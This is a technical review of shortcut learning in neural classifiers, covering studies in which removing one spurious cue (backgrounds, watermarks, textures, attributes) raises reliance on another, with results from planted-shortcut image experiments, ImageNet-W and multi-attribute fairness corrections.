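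Alavi checked the rule by fitting logistic regressions to data simulated from this model. With 100,000 examples, the rule disagreed with the fitted classifier in 0.39% of 7,680 group evaluations, and all of these cases were close to a tie. This confirms the algebra, but the simulated data satisfied the model's assumptions by construction.

### A wider gap with unchanged weights

In this version of the model, the watermark's weight is the same whether or not the method covers the background, so switching the watermark moves the score by twice its salience, 5.89, in both cases. The wider watermark gap therefore comes entirely from loss of support.

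Counting the predictions that reverse when the watermark is switched would suggest that the model relies more on the watermark once the background is covered, even though the watermark's weight stays the same. With nothing covered, switching the watermark reverses a prediction only when the bird and background disagree, which happens in 14% of the training mix. With the background covered, the watermark outweighs the bird, so switching it reverses every prediction.

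In UrbanCars, SUBG with object labels lowered accuracy with a misleading background, averaged over both kinds of object, by about 24 points. Loss of support alone can cause such a fall. In the bird example, it lowers accuracy with a misleading watermark, averaged over both kinds of background, from 50% to zero. The whole group changes at once because every photograph in it has the same margin, whereas real cars vary in how easy they are to recognise. Domain-independent training also removed the object's influence in UrbanCars but barely changed the average, so SUBG's drop still needs another explanation.

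### Why the two models disagree about weights

In Khani and Liang's model, the shortcuts overlap, and minimum-norm fitting divides the prediction between them. In Alavi's model, the shortcuts are independent given the label, so each provides separate evidence, and removing one leaves no shared part of the prediction to shift to another.

If that one assumption is changed, removing one cue can increase the weight on another in Alavi's model. Suppose the background and watermark always match each other and agree with the label 95% of the time. Together they contribute log-odds of only 2.94, because one repeats the other. If the two cues have the same scale, a slight penalty on squared weights splits this into 1.47 each. Once the method randomises the background, the watermark contributes all 2.94, so the model becomes twice as sensitive to it.

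With nothing covered, the model again fails only the group where both shortcuts disagree with the label. With the background covered, it also fails the group where only the watermark disagrees. The group accuracies are therefore identical for independent and matching shortcuts, although the watermark's weight doubles in one case and stays fixed in the other. This means a wider accuracy gap doesn't prove that the model uses the remaining shortcut more.

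Alavi also analyses training data in which the core and all uncovered shortcuts always agree with the label. The log-odds of these cues would be infinite, so salience has to be defined differently. Gradient descent approaches the max-margin classifier, which maximizes the lowest training score for the correct class at a given overall weight size. The additive rule still holds, but a cue's salience is now the square of its magnitude in the input, and covering a shortcut multiplies all remaining weights by the same factor.

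The same thing happens in Khani and Liang's one-example case, since the core weight rises from 2/3 to 1 along with the shortcut's. Scaling up all weights by the same factor changes no prediction in classification, but it matters in regression because it changes the size of the prediction. Reliance on the shortcut relative to the core can also rise in their model. If the training data cover all three directions, removing $s_2$ raises the size of the weight on $s_1$ relative to that on $z_1$ from 0.125 to 0.154.

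The max-margin version also depends on how the inputs are scaled. Doubling a shortcut's magnitude quadruples its salience in this version but has no effect in the logistic one. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) studies the same dependence on scale in linear classifiers fitted to a network's features. It proposes whitening, which gives the features equal variance and removes the correlations between them, and reports that this can substantially improve robustness. By Alavi's rule, equal scale alone would not be enough with two shortcuts, because two misleading cues of magnitude 1 still outweigh a core of magnitude 1.

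### Edits that change the core

An editing tool that replaces the background may also damage the bird or turn it into another kind, while the image keeps its old label. If a fraction $\delta$ of the accepted edits reverse the core cue in this way, the core's agreement with the label falls from $p$ to $p(1-\delta) + (1-p)\delta$. All flip groups remain correct in the logistic version as long as $\delta$ is below

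$$\delta^* = \frac{p - \sigma(R)}{2p - 1}$$

where $R$ is the sum of the uncovered saliences and $\sigma$ converts log-odds back into a probability.

In the example with three shortcuts, covering only the largest gives $\sigma(R) = 0.875$ and a tolerance of $(0.90 - 0.875)/0.80$, or about 3%. Covering the second largest too raises the tolerance to 25%, and covering all three raises it to 50%. So when coverage is barely sufficient, the edits must be very accurate.

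With noiseless data, one bad edit can make a classifier ignore the bird. Suppose the watermark matches the label in every training image, including one edited image that shows a landbird but is labeled "waterbird". If the training set also contains a correctly edited image whose covered shortcuts have the opposite values, the max-margin classifier gives the bird no weight. In Alavi's simulation, one bad edit among 1,000 examples brought worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. Adding a single genuine image with a misleading watermark gives the bird some weight again.

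### What depends on the other assumptions

The rule assumes that the method edits every training image. If it randomises the background in only half of them, the background still agrees with the label 72.5% of the time and keeps a salience of 0.97. In the bird example, the group with a misleading watermark then has a margin of 2.20 + 0.97 − 2.94, about 0.22, so the model still classifies it correctly. Half-editing thus avoids the new failure but helps the worst group less, raising the lowest margin only to −1.72, compared with −0.75 for full editing. In Alavi's simulations with half the inputs edited, only 35% of the predicted losses occurred. In the max-margin version, half-editing has the same effect as full editing, because the result depends only on which combinations of cues appear in training.

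Unequal class sizes also lower the rarer class's margins, because the classifier adds a constant in favour of the more common class. The reduction equals the log-odds of the class split. For a 60/40 split it is 0.41, enough to push the rarer class's lowest margin in the three-shortcut example from 0.25 to below zero.

In UrbanCars, the shortcuts are independent given the label because Li and colleagues set the background and object separately. Shortcuts in collected data may well occur together, and then Alavi's proofs establish neither the unchanged weights nor the guarantee for the worst group. Linearity is a further restriction, because a deep network could, for example, use the watermark only when the background is unclear, which no fixed salience would describe. Still, most of the changes in Alavi's network experiments went in the direction the additive rule predicts.

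### Competition during training

Both models describe the end result of training, while research on gradient starvation covers what happens during training. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, an example's influence on the weights is proportional to one minus the probability the network gives to the correct class. Once the background alone produces 99% confidence in the correct class, the image has a fiftieth of the influence it had at 50%, so it does little to make the network learn the bird or the watermark.

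Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect and derived a bound for it in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They assume that one feature appears in every example of a class, a second appears in only a fraction of them, and neither appears in the other class. If the fraction is 10% and training stops when the network is 99.99% confident on all examples of the class, its confidence on an input with only the second feature is at most 72%. The network would still choose the right class, but with much less confidence than it should have, since the second feature appears only in that class.

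They also brightened all the dogs and darkened all the cats in a set of photographs. A network trained on these images classified 100% of similarly altered test images correctly, but only 43.2% of unaltered ones.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines starvation more generally: one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that the stronger feature starves the weaker one in a linear approximation of a very wide network, with two classes and two slightly coupled features. This suggests that weakening a dominant shortcut should strengthen the network's response to other features, which would be weight increase. The theorem does not establish whether the core feature or a second shortcut would gain more.

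The paper discusses a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network can fit the book by learning to follow the arrows, without learning chess. Erasing the arrows would force the network to learn something else, but if the best moves were also printed in bold, it might learn to follow the bold type instead of learning chess.

The paper's remedy is spectral decoupling, the method called SD in the UrbanCars experiments. It penalizes large output scores, which stops one feature from making the network extremely confident. The paper's test used coloured digits whose colour predicted the label in training but usually pointed to the wrong label in the test. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, although its settings were tuned on the test conditions. Given colour alone, the standard and corrected networks both scored 9.4%, so both had learned the shortcut, but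 the corrected network had also learned the digit shapes. In Alavi's terms, this strengthens the core instead of covering a shortcut, so it doesn't withdraw support from any group. That may be why the same method narrowed the object gap in UrbanCars without widening the background gap.

Starvation need not last in Alavi's logistic version. Each shortcut misleads in 5% of the training images, and those images keep adding to the core's weight until it reaches its full log-odds. Starvation may persist if a network memorises these exceptions, if training stops too soon, or if the core is harder to learn than the shortcut. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer network whose correct label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input alone predicts it. A simple linear shortcut competes with this rule during training and eventually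 suppresses it. The analysis covers only one shortcut, but a second simple shortcut would have the same advantage over such a core once the first was gone.

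## Deep networks tested with exactly editable shortcuts

The additive rule predicts which groups lose accuracy when a mitigation method covers one more shortcut. To test it on deep networks, Alavi built image sets in which a program draws each shortcut and can switch it to its other value without changing the rest of the image. Every flip group can therefore contain the same test images apart from the shortcuts, so any difference in accuracy between groups comes from the shortcuts. To cover a shortcut, Alavi gave it a random value each time the network saw a training image. The results come from the same preprint as the rule, so they are not an independent test.

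### Four shortcuts on photographs of cats and dogs

The task is to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, with 4,000 training images of each animal. Alavi added four shortcuts to every image: a white or black corner patch, a slight red or blue tint, a green or magenta border, and a faint grating of horizontal or vertical stripes. Each shortcut agreed with the label 95% of the time, independently of the others. For each of the 16 possible choices of which shortcuts to cover, Alavi trained a ResNet-18, a small image network, from scratch five times and measured its accuracy on all 16 flip groups.

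Standard training reached 99.2% accuracy on the training mix and 0.0% in the worst group. Covering all four shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9% but lowered accuracy on the training mix to 73.0%, roughly what these networks can achieve from the animal alone.

Almost all of the improvement came from covering the last shortcut. Worst-group accuracy averaged 0.1% with one shortcut covered, 0.7% with two and 6.3% with three. This fits the additive rule, because the animal was a weaker cue than any of the shortcuts, so one uncovered shortcut could outweigh it. Worst-group accuracy alone would understate the progress from covering the first three, because the worst group's average score moved toward the correct answer at every step.

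There are 32 ways to add one shortcut to a covered set, and each affects 16 groups, which gives 512 comparisons. Accuracy changed significantly in 72.5% of them, and 97.6% of those changes were in the predicted direction. The comparisons reuse the same 80 networks, so they are not independent.

| Newly covered shortcut | Other uncovered shortcuts | Comparisons | Prediction | Average change (points) |
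|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the label | At least one misleads | 148 | Fall | −32.7 |
| Misleads | Any | 256 | Rise | +28.1 |
| Agrees with the label | None misleads | 108 | No change | −8.5 |

These networks combined the shortcuts almost additively, though deep networks don't have to. Alavi measured how much each shortcut alone moved each test image's score, then added these effects to predict accuracy when several shortcuts were misleading. The predictions were off by one point on average.

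Most of the 32.7-point fall seems to be loss of support. Switching an uncovered shortcut moved the score by 5.27 on average, compared with 5.50 in the standard-trained networks, so there was no general increase in weight. Weight did clearly increase in one training run, where the network barely used the grating while stronger shortcuts were available but learned it once they were gone. Randomising the grating moved the score by only 0.08 in the standard-trained network, but by 2.97 after training covered the other three shortcuts. A change in the score's scale can't explain this increase, because the largest effect of any harmless edit, such as added noise, fell from 0.93 to 0.26.

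### The groups that should not have changed

The rule predicts no change in accuracy when the newly covered shortcut agrees with the label and no other uncovered shortcut points to the wrong label. Accuracy in these groups still fell by 8.5 points on average. Most of the loss came from the 32 comparisons in which Alavi covered the last remaining shortcut, where accuracy fell by 24.5 points, compared with 1.8 points in the other 76.

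The rule treats all images in a flip group as equally easy, but the network would misclassify some cats as dogs without the help of a shortcut. Losing that shortcut is another case of loss of support, and a version of the rule that uses each image's own score predicts the drop.

### Eight shortcuts, four of them covered

Training a network to ignore several shortcuts might teach it to rely on the animal, which would make it less sensitive to other shortcuts too. To test this, Alavi added four more shortcuts to the same photographs: a second coloured patch, a small plus or cross, a coloured stripe and a checkerboard texture. Alavi then trained the network to ignore only the original four.

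In 15 of the 256 flip groups, only the new shortcuts mislead. Average accuracy on these groups fell from 89.7% to 47.3%. Accuracy fell significantly in eleven of them and rose in none, so the benefit of covering the first four shortcuts did not transfer to the new ones.

A simple vote count gives almost the same accuracy. Suppose the network gives each of the four uncovered shortcuts one equal vote, ignores the animal and guesses when there is a tie. It would be right in the four groups where one shortcut misleads, guess in the six where two do, and be wrong in the five where three or four do. Its accuracy would be (4 + 3)/15, or 46.7%. Covering the new shortcuts instead similarly lowered accuracy in the groups where only the original ones mislead, from 98.0% to 48.6%.

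### Why redundant shortcuts hide from single edits

The same count explains why testing one shortcut at a time can miss all eight. When every shortcut points to the correct label, switching one changes the vote from 8–0 to 7–1, and the prediction stays the same. A single switch can produce a tie only if at least three of the other seven already point to the wrong label. When each shortcut agrees with the label in 95% of images, this is true of about 0.4% of images, or about four of Alavi's 1,000 test images. In the experiment, randomising any one shortcut changed at most 1.3% of the standard-trained network's predictions, often too few to distinguish from the effect of a harmless edit.

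If the shortcuts never mislead in the available data, more images won't help. In Alavi's example, the core contributes 1 to the score and each of two shortcuts contributes 0.8. The score is 2.6 when all three agree, 1.0 after one shortcut switches and −0.6 after both do. No single edit changes the prediction, but the model fails whenever both shortcuts mislead.

Switching shortcuts together would reveal the problem, but eight shortcuts have 28 pairs and 255 combinations. Measuring the score takes fewer tests, because switching either shortcut alone in the two-shortcut example lowers it by 1.6.

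### Birds with a background and a watermark

In Waterbirds-2S, Alavi's dataset of bird images, the background matches the label 95% of the time and the watermark 90% of the time. The network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each of the 5,794 test birds appears in all four flip groups.

| Covered | Neither misleads (%) | Only background misleads (%) | Only watermark misleads (%) | Both mislead (%) |
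|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.6 | 91.9 | 97.3 | 66.5 |
| Background | 99.3 | 99.5 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| Watermark | 99.2 | 86.2 | 99.5 | 85.8 |
| Both | 98.3 | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.3 |

Covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Covering the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background covered, to 85.8% with the watermark covered, and to 98.2% with both covered.

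These drops are much smaller than in the cat and dog experiment because the bird was a stronger cue than the two shortcuts combined. The rule predicts that no group would fail with average scores. The losses came from harder-to-recognise birds, so the experiment supports the predicted direction of the changes but does not test their size.

Covering the background also increased the effect of switching the watermark on the raw score, from 2.6 to 3.3. The scale of the score changed too, so this increase alone doesn't show that the network gave the watermark more weight. In the one training run for which Alavi gives a full log, the effect of watermark edits grew by 9% and the effect of swapping the bird grew by 33%. The network relied less on the watermark relative to the bird than before, even though accuracy fell in the group where only the watermark misleads.

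With exact edits, Alavi could also add a known share of bad edits, which change the kind of bird but not the label. When 5% of the edits were bad, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% with only the background covered, but only from 98.2% to 96.8% with both shortcuts covered. Partial coverage tolerated fewer errors, as the linear theory predicts, but the limits Alavi had registered in advance, 10% for partial coverage and 50% for full coverage, were too high. After seeing the results, Alavi corrected the limits to about 3% and 21%, because only 21% of the birds are waterbirds, and these fit the results better.

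### What exact edits can and cannot establish

These experiments give good evidence of cause and direction. The networks differ in which shortcuts were randomised in training, and each flip group contains the same animals, so a consistent drop across training runs is hard to attribute to anything except the change in coverage.

These experiments don't show how often the effect occurs in natural data, because Alavi chose how strong the shortcuts were. In the cat and dog images, the order of importance of the original tint and grating varied across runs, so Alavi tried eight combinations of strengths and halved both. The first watermark was so faint that it caused a drop of less than one point when it was the only misleading shortcut, so Alavi made it more visible. In the eight-shortcut test, the networks didn't use some of the new cues when those cues were weaker. These choices were necessary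 to study competition between shortcuts, but they also made competition more likely, so the drops of 32.7 and 42.4 points are not estimates of what would happen on an ordinary dataset.

### Missing core features and ignored core features

When shortcuts mislead, a network can fail for two reasons. In a representation failure, its internal features contain too little information about the core for the last layer to use. In a readout failure, the features contain enough information, but the last layer gives more weight to the shortcuts. Retraining only the last layer can help distinguish the two, because it leaves the features unchanged.

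On the bird images, retraining only the last layer reached 95.7% worst-group accuracy, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network, so the failure there was mostly in how the last layer used the learned features. On the cat and dog images with four shortcuts, last-layer retraining reached only 19.0%, against about 71% for full retraining. Deep feature reweighting, using the same features, reached 43.6%, which is still below random guessing, so the standard-trained network had learned little about the animals that a new last layer could use.

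*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), which introduced deep feature reweighting, reports that standard training often learns the core features, even when the shortcut is much simpler. A shortcut that correlates perfectly with the label can prevent this. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) tested such a shortcut on a dataset that combines handwritten digits with CIFAR photographs. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy from 49.24% to 68.12%, well short of the 87.75% baseline. The network could still separate animals from vehicles with 96.83% accuracy, so it had learned the broad categories but lost some of the detail needed to tell similar classes apart.

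*Freeze then Train* (2022) gives a theoretical condition for standard training to learn the core. The core must leave much less of the label unpredicted than the shortcuts do. Alavi's two experiments loosely fit this condition. The birds identify the label almost perfectly, while the background and watermark are wrong 5% and 10% of the time. In the cat and dog experiment, networks get about 27% of images wrong from the animal alone, while each shortcut is wrong in only 5%. But the 27% error reflects how hard the animals are to learn from 8,000 tiny images more than ambiguity in the labels. The bird network was also pretrained, so training the cat and dog network from pretrained weights would be a useful control.

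Representation failures may also be hard to trace to one part of a network. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that earlier layers typically contribute more to encoding the shortcut and later layers more to losing the core features, but that neither process happens in a single layer. The best layers to retrain therefore depend on the dataset and the type of network.

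*Complexity Matters* (2024) found that networks keep shortcut features even after learning the core feature well, especially when the shortcuts are simpler. Retraining the last layer against one shortcut can therefore leave another available. Alavi observed this by training only a linear classifier on frozen features from CLIP, a network pretrained on images and text. Covering the background lowered accuracy from 96.2% to 89.5% on images where only the watermark misleads. This happened even though the classifier had no new features to use and the watermark's effect on the raw score fell from 5.6 to 4.9.

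## Shortcuts found in ImageNet, face images and decision records

Alavi and Li's team planted the shortcuts in their own datasets, but ImageNet has one that nobody added on purpose. Li's team noticed that many training images in its "carton" class, which shows cardboard boxes, have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. The characters name a carton factory or a contact person there, and Li's team suspects that the link between the watermark and the class reflects how such pictures appear on the web.

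None of the 50 carton images in ImageNet's validation set has the watermark. A standard-trained ResNet-50 classifies 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% of images across all 1,000 classes.

### A watermark on every image

To test models for this shortcut, Li and colleagues built ImageNet-W, a copy of the validation set with a semi-transparent watermark across the centre of every image. The watermark repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times. It lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 26.7 points, from 76.1% to 49.4%. The average drop over the models tested was 10.7 points, and the smallest was 3.1. On the carton images, the watermark raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 40 points, to 88%, a rise that Li and colleagues call the carton gap. A model that ignored the watermark would have a carton gap near zero.

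The drop in accuracy over all classes is an imperfect measure of the shortcut, because a watermark also covers part of the picture. One version of CLIP lost 4.4 points, but the average probability it assigned to "carton" rose by only 0.01 percentage points, so few of its new errors can have been "carton" predictions. For ResNet-50 the same probability rose by 7.56 points, much clearer evidence of the shortcut. The watermark's text also matters. When it was the English word "shortcut", ResNet-50 lost only 6.4 points and its carton gap was +8.

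Li and colleagues used existing tests for two other cues, texture and background. For texture, they used Stylized ImageNet, which repaints each photograph so that it keeps the shapes but the textures no longer match the object, and ImageNet-R, which contains sketches and other renditions of 200 classes. For background, they used ImageNet-9, which places objects on new backgrounds. The ImageNet-9 gap is the accuracy on backgrounds from random classes minus the accuracy on backgrounds from the object's own class.

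Some of the difficulty behind the texture gaps has little to do with shortcuts. A standard ResNet-50 gets only about 7% of the stylised images right, probably in part because stylising damages the shapes. Texture may also be more than one cue. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) attributes part of the problem to frequency shortcuts, particular fine or coarse patterns that a model uses to identify a class. Models that use them do worse when textures or renditions change.

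### Correcting one cue in a frozen network

For the main comparison, Li and colleagues froze the features of a trained ResNet-50 and retrained only its last layer. Each correction added copies of the training images altered with random watermarks, new textures or new backgrounds.

| Correction | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Watermark drop, all classes | Carton gap | Stylised gap | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
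| None | 76.39 | −25.40 | +30 | −69.43 | −5.19 |
| Watermark | 76.32 | −5.78 | +14 | −69.31 | −5.34 |
| Texture | 75.94 | −25.93 | +36 | −63.99 | −5.66 |
| Background | 76.03 | −25.01 | +36 | −68.41 | −4.67 |

Each correction narrowed the gap it was designed for. Texture and background augmentation both raised the carton gap from +30 to +36, while watermark augmentation left the background gap almost unchanged. Last Layer Ensemble, which covers all three cues, narrowed every gap.

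A plausible reason the other two corrections increase reliance on the watermark is that it still predicts "carton" in the altered images, while a competing cue has become less useful. Background augmentation cuts out the main object and pastes it onto another background. The watermark lies on top of the carton, so it is pasted too. Style transfer, which changes textures, keeps the outlines of the watermark's characters and can make faint ones easier to see.

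### How large the ImageNet changes are

With 50 carton images, a rise of six points is three images. Retraining the last layer without any correction had already lowered the carton gap from +40 to +30, which is five images. Every corrected network in this comparison has a smaller carton gap than the original network. The retrained network is still the fairer baseline, since every method retrains the last layer, but a rise of three images is weak evidence when retraining alone changed the gap by five.

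Background augmentation also changed the two watermark measures in opposite directions, raising the carton gap but slightly reducing the drop over all classes, which is based on 50,000 images. The carton gap is a difference, so it can grow if a correction makes the network worse at recognising cartons without the watermark.

Li and colleagues applied nine other methods to the frozen network, including Mixup, JTT and EIIL. Across all twelve methods, they marked 28 gaps as wider than the baseline. Nineteen of these are less than 10% wider, and another six are carton gaps that differ from the baseline by two to four images.

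EIIL accounts for two of the remaining three. Its watermark drop grew to 33.48 points and its background gap to 6.42, but its accuracy also fell to 71.55% on ordinary images and from about 7.0% to 5.5% on stylised ones. It seems to have become a worse classifier overall rather than exchanging one shortcut for another. The third is AugMix's background gap, which grew from −5.19 to −5.85.

All eleven methods that do not target the background widened the background gap, though by varying amounts. Part of this widening may come from a baseline gap that was small by chance, because the gap was −5.53 before the last layer was retrained, and four of the eleven methods did no worse than that.

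The results also depend on how much of the network is trained. With frozen features, Mixup, CutMix, Cutout and AugMix all produced larger carton gaps than the baseline. When the whole network was trained, all four produced smaller gaps than standard training, with CutMix reducing the gap from +40 to +22.

Texture correction is the exception, since it raised the carton gap in both settings. A ResNet-50 trained entirely on stylised images had a carton gap of +52, six images more than with standard training. But its accuracy on ordinary images was only 60.1%, and the watermark raised the probability of "carton" over all classes less than it did for the standard network.

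Even a reliable increase in the carton gap would not establish its cause. ImageNet-W changes only the watermark, which makes it a better test than comparing groups of different photographs. But the gap counts changed predictions, and these can increase just because the network has lost other evidence for its original prediction, even if the watermark's effect on the scores is no larger. Raw scores with and without the watermark, for each corrected network, would help identify the cause.

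### Pretrained models

Pretraining on more data reduced some gaps and widened others. SWAG, a model pretrained on 3.6 billion images, showed the largest contrast. With a linear probe, which trains only a linear classifier on the frozen features, its background gap was −10.39, 1.94 times the −5.36 gap of the same architecture trained on ImageNet alone. But SWAG's gap on ImageNet-R was smaller, at −19.79 compared with −50.36 for the ImageNet-only model.

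Li and colleagues also tested a version of SWAG whose whole network had been fine-tuned on ImageNet, and its background gap was only −4.44. The same pretraining can therefore look worse or better than the comparison, depending on how the model is adapted. Another linear probe, on MoCov3, which learned from ImageNet without labels, had a watermark drop of 16.0 points, compared with 6.7 for standard training.

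These comparisons show that a model can be robust to one cue and sensitive to another, but they do not test mitigation. Nobody removed a cue from these models, which also differ from their comparison models in several ways, including training data, training objective and overall accuracy. Larger datasets can also contain the same shortcut. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a collection of web images used to pretrain some versions of CLIP, and those versions had carton gaps of +12 to +16.

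All of these models date from before 2023. *SwordBench* (2026) tests CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 with text watermarks on ten ImageNet classes. It suggests that DINOv2, which learned from images alone, does not learn to attend to text in a picture as the other two do. But the benchmark plants the shortcut by giving each class its own watermark during training, and this part of the benchmark varies no other cue.

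In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing several cues together. They trained models on versions of ImageNet-9 with informative backgrounds, added watermarks, or both, then tested them on images with random backgrounds and watermarks. Models trained with informative backgrounds alone did worst, those trained with watermarks alone did best, and those trained with both fell in between.

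The model trained on images without the watermark was therefore less accurate when backgrounds were misleading. Zhao and colleagues infer that eliminating one shortcut may increase reliance on a stronger one. Their comparison is consistent with this, but it measures accuracy under different training sets, and these watermarks too were added by the researchers.

### Robustness to noise and to fog

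Earlier research on image corruptions found a similar trade-off with larger effects. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with random noise added and tested them on 15 kinds of corruption. They also tested networks trained with AutoAugment, which applies a varied mix of image transformations, and networks trained on every corruption except the one being tested.

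| Test images | Standard training (%) | Noise added (%) | AutoAugment (%) | All other corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 96.9 | 95.5 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 78.3 | 93.4 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 94.6 | 90.6 |
| Low contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 95.3 | 90.2 |

Training with noise raised accuracy on images with shot noise by about 25 points but lowered it by 18 on foggy images and 25 on low-contrast ones. On ImageNet, it likewise raised accuracy on images with Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 69.6% and lowered accuracy on foggy images from 57.2% to 47.4%. These changes are far larger than most in the frozen-network comparison.

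Yin and colleagues explain the trade-off through spatial frequency. High frequencies carry fine detail, and low frequencies carry the coarse pattern of gradual changes in brightness across an image. Noise mostly disturbs fine detail, so a network trained with noise learns to ignore that detail and use the coarse pattern, which fog and low contrast mostly disturb.

To test the frequency explanation, they added disturbances limited to particular frequencies. When only the lowest frequencies were disturbed, the standard network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one. The noise-trained network was much more accurate when the high frequencies were disturbed. These results support the explanation, although error counts can't distinguish an increase in weight from a loss of support here either.

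Frequency does not fully explain how a network responds to a corruption. Yin and colleagues also trained a network with noise that had the same frequency profile as fog. The network became less sensitive to low-frequency disturbances, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%.

More varied training mostly avoided the trade-off. AutoAugment improved accuracy on all but one of the corruptions, and *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) likewise describes mixtures of low-, middle- and high-frequency augmentations as effective. It singles out AugMix, which widened the carton and background gaps in the frozen ResNet-50. Evidently, a method can cover many kinds of corruption and still not cover a watermark.

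The networks trained on all corruptions but one beat standard training on 12 of the 13 held-out corruptions that Yin and colleagues could test, and did less than a point worse on the other, brightness. In Alavi's experiment with eight planted shortcuts, by contrast, covering four did not help with the other four. A likely reason is that corruptions fall into groups of similar types. A network tested on shot noise had already trained on impulse noise and speckle noise, whereas planted shortcuts such as a coloured stripe and a corner patch have little in common.

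The corruption results resemble the whac-a-mole effect in that a model that ignores one source of information comes to depend on what remains. However, fine and coarse patterns are not shortcuts in the strict sense, because both carry information about the object itself.

### Lipstick, earrings and hair colour

Khani and Liang tested their theory on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes. They trained a small network to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick. The network received one or two attributes as inputs separate from the photograph, so they could remove or change an attribute exactly, without editing the image. They used only 1,000 labelled examples for training, which suits a theory about models with too little data to determine their weights.

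According to the paper's text, one model received hair colour and earrings, and the other received only earrings. The table's rows list a necklace instead of earrings, and its caption lists hair colour and lipstick. The text is probably right, because the second model's results match those of the earrings model in another table.

| Group | Hair colour and earrings (%) | Earrings only (%) |
|---|---|---|
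| All | 83.9 | 83.5 |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 85.0 | 85.4 |
| Earrings, no lipstick | 37.0 | 33.3 |
| Lipstick, no earrings | 81.8 | 79.6 |
| Both | 94.2 | 95.0 |

When hair colour was removed, accuracy for people with earrings but no lipstick fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. This group makes up only 3.4% of the data, but the drop is unlikely to be due to chance because the result is an average over 50 runs, with a standard deviation of about one point.

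Accuracy fell in both groups where earrings point to the wrong answer and rose slightly in both groups where they point to the right one, which suggests that the network gave earrings more weight. If it had only lost hair colour as a cue, accuracy would more likely have fallen in all four groups.

Robust accuracy, measured with the earrings input set to its most harmful value, fell from 68.5% to 66.7%. The gap between ordinary and robust accuracy, a sign that the model relies on earrings, grew from 15.4 to 16.8 points. The effect is small but in the direction the minimum-norm theory predicts. The test removed an input column, which is simpler than removing a cue from the pixels, and hair colour was still visible in the photographs.

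### Fairness for one attribute at the expense of another

A related problem arises in models trained on decision records. A lender might correct a model for differences by sex and then find larger differences by race. In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested 11 correction methods on five datasets about income, reoffending, loan default and healthcare use. Each dataset has two protected attributes, sex and either race or age. The researchers corrected for one attribute and measured fairness for the other.

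The study tested each method in 120 scenarios, using four types of model and three fairness measures. The simplest measure is the difference between two groups in the share of people who receive the favourable decision. The other two compare error rates. Unlike the accuracy gaps used for shortcuts, all three compare outcomes between groups of people and do not test whether the model uses the attribute.

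Fairness for the other attribute got worse in 57.5% of scenarios on average, and in 29.1% the worsening was both statistically significant and large. The 57.5% is only modestly above the roughly 50% expected if corrections moved the other attribute's fairness up or down at random.

Results also varied widely around the average, depending heavily on how a method makes its correction. Fair-SMOTE, META and reject option classification each made fairness for the other attribute worse in 82% to 88% of scenarios, with large effects in 63% to 69%. The other eight methods made it worse in 47% of scenarios on average, with large effects in 15%.

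When a prediction is uncertain, reject option classification gives the favourable decision to members of the disadvantaged group and the unfavourable one to members of the advantaged group. Chen and colleagues point out that predictions tend to be uncertain for people who are advantaged in one respect and disadvantaged in the other, such as non-white men and white women.

Suppose a lender's model is uncertain about 100 non-white men and 100 white women, and approves half of each group. To correct for sex, the method approves all the women and rejects all the men. Among these 200 people, the approval rate rises from 50% to 100% for white applicants and falls from 50% to zero for non-white applicants. The method changes only the final decisions, so the underlying model uses race no more than before. Fairness by race therefore gets worse without any increase in weight or loss of support inside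 the model.

Fair-SMOTE works on the training data instead. It adds synthetic records to balance one attribute, which can make the other less balanced.

Chen and colleagues also found that a correction did less harm when the two protected attributes were more positively correlated. If the same people are disadvantaged in both respects, helping them in one helps in the other. Across the ten combinations of dataset and corrected attribute, the rank correlation between the harm and the attributes' correlation was −0.64. This relationship may not hold more widely, because the attributes were only weakly correlated in every dataset (−0.07 to 0.10), and two healthcare datasets with almost the same correlation had quite different results.

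Correcting for both attributes together often worked. Chen and colleagues measured the largest difference between any two subgroups, such as white men and non-white women. Three methods reduced it in at least 90% of scenarios, but reject option classification reduced it in only 6.7%. Chen and colleagues advise against applying a method to one attribute and then the other, because the second correction can undo the first. For example, if a method reweights the records to balance race, the new weights can undo the earlier balance for sex.

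Correcting for both lowered accuracy only slightly more than correcting for one, by 2.4% on average instead of 2.1%. The loss in F1 score, which gives more weight to errors on the rarer outcome, roughly doubled from 0.8% to 1.7%.

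## Removing one bias at a time in natural language inference

Researchers have also corrected text models for one known shortcut at a time, often in natural language inference (NLI). In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open (labeled "neutral").

### Four known biases

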